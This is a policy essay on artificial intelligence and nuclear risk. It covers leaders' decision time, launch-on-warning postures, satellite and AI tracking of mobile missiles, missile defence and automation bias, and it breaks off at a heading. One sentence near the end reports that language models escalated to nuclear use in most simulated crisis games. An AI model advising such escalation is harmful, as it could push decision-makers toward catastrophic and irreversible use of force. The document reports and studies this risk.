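Keating worries most, however, that leaders will rely on AI for advice and be influenced by its errors. The timetable makes this worse, since a president with two minutes can do little to test the advice. AI might slightly reduce the time pressure but make what remains more harmful.

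The deadline also applies to only part of the American force. In Blair's timeline, submarines begin launching at minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to explode. Bombers begin firing cruise missiles or dropping bombs eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. A president willing to lose the silo missiles could therefore gain far more time than any software could provide, as long as the president or a successor survived and could still send orders.

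### A short decision, a short crisis and an early first use

AI could give a president more time to decide and still bring nuclear war sooner. The seven minutes in Blair's timeline start only after someone has launched a missile. By then a crisis may already have lasted for weeks, and either side could have used nuclear weapons first at any point. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in situations other than launch on warning.

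The Cuban Missile Crisis shows how much these lengths of time can differ. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missiles on 14 October 1962. Analysts identified them the next day, President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th, and he announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. With modern image-recognition software, Kennedy might have learned of the missiles a day or so earlier. He could have used that day for more discussion, but he could have lost it if the Soviets had reacted faster.

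SIPRI argues that AI can shorten a crisis even if nobody connects it to nuclear weapons. If conventional forces detect threats and coordinate responses faster, leaders may have to react before they understand what the other side intends. Slovic and Lin also warn that AI could speed up escalation spirals. A timeline that begins with a missile launch would leave out both effects.

Earlier warning can lead to earlier nuclear use. Hays describes an imaginary crisis in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles and American satellites detect ambiguous heat signals that could be preparations for launch. Suppose that software combined these signs and estimated an 80 per cent chance of an attack within the next hour. The president would have up to an hour to think, rather than Blair's seven minutes. But the president could also use that hour to strike first, and by the software's estimate there would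 be a 20 per cent chance that Russia had not been about to attack. SIPRI notes that a state that believes an attack is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike as its best option.

### American and Russian launch policies

The United States deliberately keeps its launch policy ambiguous. Hays lists three choices: firing once the warning of a large attack is unambiguous, waiting for the first nuclear explosions, and riding out the whole attack before responding. American plans contain elements of all three. Hays calls the second choice "launch under attack", but Lewis uses that term for firing before the incoming missiles destroy their targets. The president has to meet Blair's 17-minute deadline only if the United States is to fire before the first explosions.

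Documents at the National Security Archive show that the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote options to launch on warning or under attack into the main American nuclear war plan. These options let a president fire early but do not require it.

Russia's policy describes the conditions for nuclear use more openly. A decree President Putin signed in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, or that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off in large numbers and crossed the border. It also allows nuclear use if an attack on important sites would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, or if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. SIPRI notes that both Russia and the United States reserve the option of using nuclear weapons first against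 a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones.

The decree permits nuclear use under these conditions but doesn't require it, and it doesn't explain what makes information "reliable". Software could affect that judgement by giving commanders a confident answer before they would have reached one themselves. The risk is probably greatest with drones and cruise missiles, because many of them carry conventional warheads and Russia would have to judge the purpose of the attack as well as its size. Russian leaders may still plan to wait for explosions, as the Soviet leadership did in 1983, but the decree doesn't commit them to that.

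### China's early warning counterstrike

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and its long-standing plan to retaliate only after an attack doesn't require its leaders to decide within 30 minutes. They can wait to learn who attacked and how badly.

The Pentagon believes China is developing an "early warning counterstrike", which is essentially launch on warning. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes prompt launch as a major departure from China's earlier policy. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China, as quoted by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then add data.

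These times are close to the American ones. Blair expects American satellites to detect a launch after about a minute and warning teams to report by minute 4. If an alert reached a Chinese command centre at minute 4 of a 30-minute flight, 26 minutes would remain to assess the warning, reach the leadership, decide and launch. With a 15-minute flight from a submarine, 11 minutes would remain. We cannot tell from these figures how much of this time Chinese leaders would get, because China has published no equivalent of Blair's timeline. An alert is also only the first report of a possible attack, and the Pentagon's figures do not cover how often such reports are wrong.

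China's system for detecting an attack and striking back before the missiles land is probably still incomplete. A former Chinese officer wrote that China could do this within minutes (The Japan Times, 2020), but the Pentagon expects China to keep refining the system and training with it for the rest of this decade (The Washington Times, 2025). The Pentagon also thinks the missiles in China's new silo fields are "very likely" meant to support the system (Breaking Defense, 2025).

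Launch on warning could be consistent with China's no-first-use promise, as CSIS has pointed out, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China's launch would be the first use of nuclear weapons, even though its leaders believed they were retaliating.

Some Chinese analysts think AI could reduce that danger. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found several who expect it to improve sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. American supporters of AI hope for the same things. But Richter and Tom also found a strong emphasis on reacting quickly in Chinese writing. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, calls for rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and hardly mentions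 false alarms. More recently, a Chinese defence university publication praised an official at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

That official's work is some of the closest available evidence for the critics' claim that armed forces will choose speed over checking. It doesn't show that AI caused the choice, and praise in a military publication is a weak guide to how officers would handle a real warning. But the choice fits a longer pattern. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. China's worry makes sense for a state that long had a small nuclear force and feared losing it.

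Some Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. In 2021, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces would make false alarms more likely. Most of the remedies that Richter and Tom found were technical, such as combining several scans before reporting a target. They conclude that China probably prefers such fixes to political rules that would slow its response, but acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to judge China's actual procedures with high confidence.

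AI is probably not the main reason for China's move toward launch on warning. The satellites, radars and silos came first, and each would make launch on warning more practical even without machine learning. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes China as accelerating its work on military AI. If Chinese leaders came to trust software to filter out false alarms, they might accept a launch policy they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

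To use the faster warning fully, China would also have to keep many more missiles armed in peacetime. It is thought to store nearly all its ICBM warheads separately from the missiles, and a missile without a warhead cannot carry out a nuclear counterstrike within 26 minutes, however quickly the warning arrives.

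## Could satellites and AI make mobile missiles findable enough to strike first?

China can keep its warheads in storage because it expects some of its truck-mounted launchers to survive an attack. Satellites and AI will probably help an attacker find more of those launchers, but a disarming first strike has to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. Most published tracking studies suggest that no country could yet do this to launchers that have left their bases and take sensible precautions. Launchers parked in their garrisons are much easier targets. A government that fears losing its missiles may act long before an opponent could destroy them.

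### Why mobile launchers survive

A missile truck has almost no protection against a nuclear explosion, so it is safe only if the attacker doesn't know where it will be when the warhead arrives. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) uses an estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away. A hardened silo could survive the same explosion at a few hundred metres.

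According to Glaser and Fetter (2016), to survive a first strike, a mobile missile force needs many launchers in the field with their warheads, spread over a large area and away from sites that an opponent knows. Before China could disperse its force this way, its warheads would have to leave storage in special rail cars and vehicles, with armed escorts. An attacker who noticed this movement could destroy the storage sites, or a bridge or tunnel on the route.

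Trucks also need more communication than silos because their crews must be told where to go and when, while silo crews need only the order to fire. Paul Bracken, an American strategist, makes this point in *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016). Each message gives an opponent another chance to locate the truck by its radio or break into the network. Bracken therefore expects hacking to help an opponent a great deal in finding the trucks.

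### What AI would do in the hunt

AI can search far more images than people can, but it can't find a launcher that no sensor recorded. In a hypothetical example, satellites photograph 100 launchers and 100,000 heavy lorries on the roads. A classifier that recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 lorries, far too many targets to attack.

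A second sensor with the same error rates could check each result. If its errors were independent, only about ten lorries would still be mistaken for launchers, but the number of launchers correctly identified would fall to 90 out of 100, because each check that removes lorries can also remove launchers. Finding 90 would be a major success in a conventional war, but after a nuclear first strike the other ten could destroy the attacker's cities.

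Software could also predict where a launcher will go. Li estimates that China's DF-31 missile and its truck weigh about 56 tonnes and are 18 metres long, close to the limits for ordinary Chinese roads. A program could combine those limits with maps of bridges and known launch sites and records of past exercises. Its predictions would work best against crews with regular habits. If a crew chose at random among ten equally good hiding places, even a perfect program would have only a one in ten chance of picking the right one.

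AI could also direct sensors. Staff can direct imaging satellites to check where a few moving vehicles stopped, but software could do this for thousands. Finding mobile missiles this way would still require enough satellites, which the stalled Custody Layer programme has yet to provide.

### The case that a disarming strike is becoming feasible

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that more accurate weapons and better sensors are undermining hardening and concealment, the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons.

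The case that a first strike could succeed is strongest for silos. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two Minuteman III warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today. Better accuracy also makes it practical to aim a third warhead at the same silo, because one explosion is less likely to destroy the next warhead. If each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, a third raises the chance of destroying the silo from 96 to 99.2 per cent. Against China's 343 silos, the expected number of survivors would fall from about 14 to three.

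Accuracy matters much less against trucks, because a miss of 100 metres makes little difference when the lethal radius is about three kilometres. The argument that mobile missiles are vulnerable therefore depends on sensors. Press points to drones that circle outside enemy airspace, ground sensors that pick up the sound and vibration of vehicles, and AI that sorts the data. A camera might miss a launcher under trees, but the launcher's radio signals might still give away its position. Glaser and Fetter cite research by Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that the United States invested heavily in intercepting signals from Soviet mobile missiles and had some success in locating them.

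Bracken argues in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the search for mobile missiles is extending to nuclear ones. This is plausible, because a satellite that can follow a conventional missile truck can also follow a nuclear one. Other countries can use the same methods against American forces. Wermeling's *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (2026) examines how American Army and Marine launchers might survive Chinese surveillance.

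RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American military, held workshops on AI and nuclear risk in May and June 2017. According to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, the resulting report described locating and targeting every enemy launcher as "extremely technically challenging". But it warned that a modest improvement in combining data about missiles could undermine an opponent's sense of security. The report therefore supports Lieber and Press more on the danger than on the feasibility of a strike.

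The best-known wartime hunt for mobile missiles failed. In 1991 the United States flew about 1,000 sorties over six weeks to search for Iraq's Scud missiles. It controlled the air and had radar aircraft overhead, but it had no confirmed success against any of about 30 launchers, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. Glaser and Fetter note, however, that American forces had not studied Iraqi hiding places before the war. They often located launchers, but not precisely enough to hit them with conventional weapons. A nuclear warhead wouldn't need such precision. China's DF-31A should also be easier to find than a Scud, because it is ten times heavier and travels with a convoy. On the other hand, China is much larger than Iraq and has far better air defences.

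### How many radar satellites would it take?

An attacker who wanted to follow a whole missile force would need radar as well as optical satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud limit optical satellites to observing the ground about 30 per cent of the time. They checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

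They also summarise a 2007 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study of radar satellites for tracking missile launchers. Its most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, and as much again to operate for 20 years. In the 2021 doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated different groups of satellites and nuclear attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power.

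| Study | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, in Fetter and Sankaran | 21 large satellites | can image a given area 20–40% of the time; can observe fairly fast vehicles 40–67% of the time at best |
| CBO, in Fetter and Sankaran | imaging 75% of the time, at one-metre resolution | 88 satellites |
| Li | 21 satellites; launcher drives at 20 km/h and uses cover | no continuous tracking |
| Li | launcher reflects one-fifth as much radar energy | 50 satellites for the same coverage |
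| Li | launcher reflects one-fiftieth as much | 200 satellites for the same coverage |
| MacDonald | simulated tracking and attack | 50 or more satellites; a few hundred billion dollars |

Cost is becoming a weaker objection. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Each can survey only about one-hundredth of the area covered by one of CBO's large satellites, so matching the 21 large ones would take about 2,100 small ones, at roughly $10–21 billion. This comparison favors the small satellites because it omits launch and replacement costs and assumes the satellites could detect slow trucks. But companies now operate thousands of satellites, so the number alone no longer makes the idea implausible.

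Satellites that cover an area constantly can still lose track of a missile truck. Li describes how a DF-31 crew could exploit the satellites' predictable orbits. A three-storey building beside the road would hide the truck from any satellite less than 51 degrees above the horizon, leaving the radar less than a one in four chance of seeing it. Rows of trees could hide it almost completely. The truck would also disappear from moving-target data for 36 to 100 seconds whenever it drove at right angles to the radar's line of sight. If it turned at a busy junction during that time, the radar might then pick up the wrong vehicle.

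AI could reduce such mistakes by comparing the vehicles' length, speed and route before and after the gap, but the risk of losing the right truck adds up over repeated handovers. In Li's example, one satellite can watch a place for about 13 minutes before another has to take over, which means about 110 handovers a day. If each handover had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping the right truck, the chance of still following it after a day would be about 33 per cent. If the truck was lost, the operator would have to find it again.

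Countries that hide mobile missiles also have cheap ways to respond. Li suggests putting the truck inside a flat-sided box that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. In theory, this could raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to as many as 2,139, though a real box would work less well. China could also keep launchers in tunnels, jam the radars or attack the satellites. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think AI could also help hide missiles, by generating false radio traffic from hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

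MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that much of the debate assumes crews will operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in routine could keep the missiles safe today. Press replies to sceptics that AI is good at detecting faint patterns in noisy data and will improve with more data. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may not reveal all its tricks in peacetime exercises. The attacker's software would then encounter the hidden ones only during the attack, with no chance to learn from its mistakes. This argument seems stronger, because a first strike has to succeed on the first attempt.

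### How many warheads would one launcher take?

A mobile launcher that has been found can still escape by moving while the missile is in flight. Suppose a satellite locates a launcher just as an ICBM takes off on a 30-minute flight, and the launcher then drives at 50 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. When the warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. A warhead with a lethal radius of three kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres. Covering the whole area would take more than 69 such warheads, because the circles they cover have to overlap to leave no gaps.

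If each launcher required 69 warheads, the roughly 1,370 American warheads on ICBMs and submarines would be enough for about 20 launchers, far fewer than Russia's 198 or China's 132.

Delay enlarges the search area further. The table uses the same speed and lethal radius to compare an ICBM with a submarine-launched missile, which Li assumes has a 14-minute flight.

| Weapon | Age of the sighting at launch | Possible distance travelled | Search area, in warhead areas |
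|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 15 minutes | 37.5 km | 156 |
| ICBM | 1 minute | 25.8 km | 74 |
| ICBM | none | 25 km | 69 |
| Submarine missile | 15 minutes | 24.2 km | 65 |
| Submarine missile | 1 minute | 12.5 km | 17 |
| Submarine missile | none | 11.7 km | 15 |

If AI cut the time between sighting a mobile launcher and firing at it from 15 minutes to one, the area the launcher could reach before an ICBM arrived would shrink by about half. For the submarine missile it would shrink by almost three-quarters, so faster analysis helps nearby weapons most.

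The result also depends on the warhead's explosive power. Press gives 335 kilotons for the Minuteman III, and the destructive radius grows with the cube root of the explosive power. Scaling up Li's figure gives a radius of about 4.3 kilometres, so the search area is about 34 times the area one warhead can destroy, rather than 69 times. Attacking a large force would still take too many warheads.

Roads help the attacker more. Li calculates the number of warheads needed by dividing the length of road the launcher could reach by the length one warhead can destroy. Li gives China's road density as 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, so the area in the ICBM example contains about 334 kilometres of road. Each warhead can destroy up to six kilometres, so the attacker needs about 56. If the area has only one road and no junctions, the launcher has to be somewhere on a 50-kilometre stretch, and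 about nine warheads are enough. If the attacker also knows which way the launcher is driving, the number falls to about five.

Glaser and Fetter's estimates rely on this kind of prediction. They calculated that destroying 25 Chinese launchers might require as few as 25 weapons if the launchers stood still, or 100 to 300 if they were moving in predictable directions along roads. At the rate for moving launchers, destroying China's current 132 mobile launchers would require about 530 to 1,580 weapons. Two warheads for each Chinese silo would add 686. The United States would have to use most or all of its deployed missile warheads, leaving few or none to deter Russia.

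An attacker can't correct an ICBM's aim after launch. If a mobile launcher turns off the road ten minutes later, the warhead will still go to the predicted place. Press explains that American designers avoid making nuclear weapons depend on outside signals, partly because an enemy could use such a link to corrupt the weapon. Early warning adds to the problem, because the defender could order its crews to change course while the missiles are in flight. ICBMs are therefore useful against launchers that stay in one place, but they are poor weapons against moving ones unless the attacker can predict their position half an hour ahead.

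### How many launchers would survive?

If the attacker has enough warheads and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five launchers survive on average. The 95 per cent has to cover both finding and hitting a launcher, for example a 97 per cent chance of finding it and a 98 per cent chance of destroying it once found. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100).

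| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The attacker needs about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. Nobody could demonstrate that performance with peacetime tests.

The outcomes for different launchers might not be independent, especially if the attacker used the same AI system to find them all. In an extreme case, the software works perfectly in 95 attacks out of 100, but in the other five the defender has a disguise that fools it completely. The average number of survivors is still five. The chance of destroying every launcher rises to 95 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 survive. The attacker might not know which case it faced, since it would learn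 little from exercises about a disguise the defender had kept secret.

Destroying every missile truck would still leave submarines at sea. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for their argument about American missile submarines. Radar satellites are unlikely to find submarines. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no surface waves that radar could detect.

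How many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" in each case. Wu concludes that China has set a very low standard for effective deterrence. China lived with vulnerable forces for decades, which is evidence against the view that any gain in tracking makes an attack likely. But Press notes that leaders may be more willing to gamble on a first strike in an intense crisis or a war than in peacetime.

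### A surprise attack on parked launchers

The easiest time to attack mobile missiles is before they leave their bases. The blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale) argues that the most feasible first strike would come without warning in peacetime, when most launchers are in their garrisons. Submarine-launched missiles could reach the garrisons in under ten minutes. Planners already know where the garrisons are, so this attack would depend less on AI tracking than an attack on launchers in the field would.

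The post says that Russia and China both keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, but Glaser and Fetter say Russia's standard procedure is to keep some in the field. Even if Russia had only a tenth of its mobile launchers in the field, an attacker would still have to find about 20. China's launchers are more exposed because, according to Glaser and Fetter, they leave their bases only for occasional training. China's new silos and warning satellites partly offset this by giving China a better chance to fire before the attacker's warheads land.

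The post considers only whether such an attack is technically possible, in a scenario set in the mid-2030s. It assumes that AI will make satellites, interceptors and weapons much cheaper. AI already does much of the software work the scenario requires, but factories and rocket launches take longer to speed up. The defender would probably notice thousands of new satellites and could then send more launchers on patrol, which would be much quicker than building the satellites.

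### What missile defence would add

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike more attractive, because the defence would have to stop only the few missiles that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against ICBMs, and pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. The table applies these figures to the 100 launchers above, assuming that interceptors fail independently and that the attacked country has no other missiles.

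| Case, with invented attacks | Objects that look like warheads | Interceptors per object | Warheads that get through on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first strike: 100 missiles, one warhead each | 100 | fewer than 1 | 76 |
| 5 survivors, one warhead each | 5 | 8 or 9 | almost none |
| 5 survivors, one warhead and three good decoys each | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 survivors, four warheads each | 20 | 2 | 4 |

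A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could therefore stop five simple missiles. Decoys or extra warheads would quickly reduce its chance of success. Shared failures would also reduce it, because if one interceptor fails to distinguish the warhead from a decoy, the next eight may fail in the same way.

Radars are improving as well. Press reports that new semiconductors have made a type of American naval radar about 35 times more sensitive. Detection range grows with the fourth root of sensitivity, so the new radar can detect the same object from about 2.4 times as far away. Press thinks such improvements will weaken retaliation after a first strike, though they won't make a defence impenetrable.

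The Golden Dome programme also includes plans for interceptors in orbit, which could attack a missile before it releases decoys. Each interceptor would be out of range most of the time, so stopping a large attack would require a huge number of them. If keeping one within reach of a launch site took 1,000 in orbit (an invented figure), stopping five missiles fired together from one area would take 5,000, and stopping 100 would take 100,000.

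*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that a useful constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government would have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Stein and colleagues also think that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Their estimate is a better guide to the near future than pimpale's suggestion that AI could make about 100,000 interceptors affordable, because that suggestion depends on savings nobody has yet demonstrated.

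But Russia and China can't safely assume that the defence would fail. A planner in Beijing has to consider the worst case, in which American tracking works well and interceptors stop most of the missiles that survive a first strike. To that planner, the tracking and the interceptors each make the other more dangerous. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* similarly argues that missile defence and conventional strikes on nuclear forces together "compress the margin of survivability".

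### The pressure to use or lose the missiles

A state that believes its launchers are vulnerable can become dangerous even if it is wrong. RAND's 2018 report warned that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already worked. Secrecy makes this worse because a government can't see how well an opponent's tracking software works. Press writes that even those who doubt AI will find the launchers accept that commanders will be less confident that their launchers will survive.

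A state that worries its missiles could be found can build more of them in peacetime. Defense Priorities, an American research organisation that favours military restraint, judged in 2022 that China's nuclear build-up was probably meant to protect its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American capabilities could push China either to expand its force or to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming attack lands. China has since expanded its force and appears to be moving towards launch on warning, though it may have had other reasons.

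A crisis leaves less time for such measures. Glaser and Fetter describe several ways in which fear of a disarming strike could lead China to use nuclear weapons:

- China might carry out a limited nuclear strike early in a war over Taiwan, before the United States could remove that option.
- It might launch on a false warning, because it couldn't afford to wait for better evidence.
- It might give field commanders the authority and the means to fire if Beijing were destroyed, and one of them might misunderstand an order or fire without permission.

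Dispersing mobile launchers can create a danger because they become harder to destroy once they are in the field. An attacker who sees them preparing to leave therefore has only a short time to strike. Fetter and Sankaran point out that seeing these preparations requires much less than continuous tracking, since the attacker only has to notice activity at known bases. AI could do this now or soon, because the software would compare new images of the same few places with old ones. This might be the most important use of AI in the hunt for mobile missiles. It would make nuclear use faster because the attacker would have to decide whether to strike before the launchers left, even if no one had yet launched a missile.

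Glaser and Fetter think it extremely unlikely that the United States would attack just because China had begun to mobilise, unless American leaders already thought nuclear war was quite likely. They worry more about a series of reactions in which China disperses its launchers because it fears an attack, and American officials see this as preparation for a Chinese attack. The Americans then have to decide whether to strike before the remaining launchers leave. China, expecting this, has a reason to disperse its launchers even earlier in the next crisis.

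Some strategists argue that this danger is useful because China will be more careful about starting a conventional war that could easily become nuclear. Glaser and Fetter reply that a large conventional war would carry a serious nuclear risk anyway. They add that the extra pressure can't prevent a war that grows out of a small confrontation nobody expected to escalate, but can make that war more likely to become nuclear.

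Exaggerating the ability to track launchers could also do harm. Li argued in 2007 that China could reduce the risk of an accident or theft by moving its missiles without warheads in peacetime, as long as it trusted them to stay hidden. If American officials convinced Beijing that they could follow every launcher, China might put warheads on the missiles before sending them out. The United States would then face more missiles ready to fire, even if its satellites could not follow them.

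## How far do people follow machine advice, and what do language models advise?

An American official who learns that Chinese launchers are leaving their bases has to judge whether China wants to protect them or fire them. Armed forces plan to use AI for decision support, so software might help the official make that judgement. The danger depends on what the software advises and how readily people accept its advice.

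Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately. In experiments on identifying aircraft, people usually rejected a machine's wrong advice when they could check it, and military cadets did so more often than other young adults. Language models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons when researchers asked them for a single decision, but they escalated to nuclear use in most simulated crisis games.

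### Experiments with an AI assistant

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to ignore a machine despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews usually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification.

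To measure both tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An assistant, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The experimenters randomly made the advice right half the time.

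How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. If political leaders follow the same pattern, the riskiest users are those who have heard a good deal about AI but have never had to find its mistakes.

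In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Apart from the practice scores, the table covers only the easier trials with AI advice.

| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
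| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept first answer after correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate how often automation bias occurred, because the total appears to include trials in which the advice was right. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only wrong advice. They also adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, so better aircraft recognition alone doesn't explain the cadets' advantage.

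Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence of widespread algorithm aversion, which is doubtful. The advice would have been correct in around 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 trials with correct advice. Many had probably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

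The cadets also switched more often when the instructions described the assistant as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the assistant was supposed to be an AI or a person. Relying more on a well-tested assistant is sensible, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy. Officers with the same habit would rely most on software that their own command had certified, so they would need that certification to be accurate.

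### Why nuclear warning may be a harder test

The favourable results come from trials in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder trials, which hid one of the aircraft's features, because nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was correct. Much nuclear advice is closer to the advice in those harder trials. An officer may be able to compare a reported launch with radar data, but has no similar reference for checking advice about why an opponent has moved its missiles.

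The assistant in the experiment was also wrong half the time, although participants saw no running score of its accuracy. A useful warning program would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers would place great trust in a program that had correctly dismissed harmless signals for ten years, so they might be least prepared for its first serious mistake.

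The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. In nuclear warning, these would include missing a real launch that software had filtered out. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and their stakes were far lower than those in a warning centre, since they took the test for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks.

Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that military users will always accept machine advice. Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 is further evidence. The cadets' training in AI may explain part of their advantage, although the study didn't test this. They may also have differed from the public in other ways, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

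### Slovic and Lin on the limits of judgement

Choosing a nuclear response is very different from identifying an aircraft. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt have studied that choice with a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays a president with minutes to respond to a reported missile attack. A later manuscript by Weiner, Kütt and others examines how the options available affect decisions in a nuclear crisis (listed by Slovic, 2026, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*).

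An October 2026 article by Slovic and Lin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* centers on the same question. They argue that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or gives false information, because leaders judge badly in predictable ways and AI could make those weaknesses worse.

One weakness is psychic numbing, in which people's concern doesn't grow with the number of victims. Another is that attention narrows in a crisis, when goals such as saving troops or stopping an attack are vivid and the famine and climate damage that would follow a nuclear war seem remote. Too much information from AI could strain attention further. Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as a sign of possible preparation. The danger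 in this example comes from the official's interpretation.

Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. It described a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and offered a nuclear strike on a major city as a quicker way to end it without further American troop deaths. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 per cent supported it. In another group, which read that it would kill two million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

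Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing two million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look better. That means about 35 per cent supported the smaller strike, only slightly more than the 31.6 per cent who supported it when it was the only nuclear option. The evidence for this effect is therefore weaker than the evidence for numbing.

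The participants were members of the public answering questions about an imaginary war, and none had an AI adviser. But the finding matters for software that prepares strike options. Showing a president five nuclear options instead of one could make some form of nuclear use more likely even if every casualty estimate were accurate, so checking the software's facts would not reveal the problem.

In the same experiment, putting the options side by side made people much less willing to kill two million civilians. Software might help by presenting options this way, always including a non-nuclear one and showing the long-term effects of each choice next to the immediate military gain. Someone would have to choose this design before a crisis, because a president with only a few minutes couldn't change it.

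### A false report about a Chinese ship

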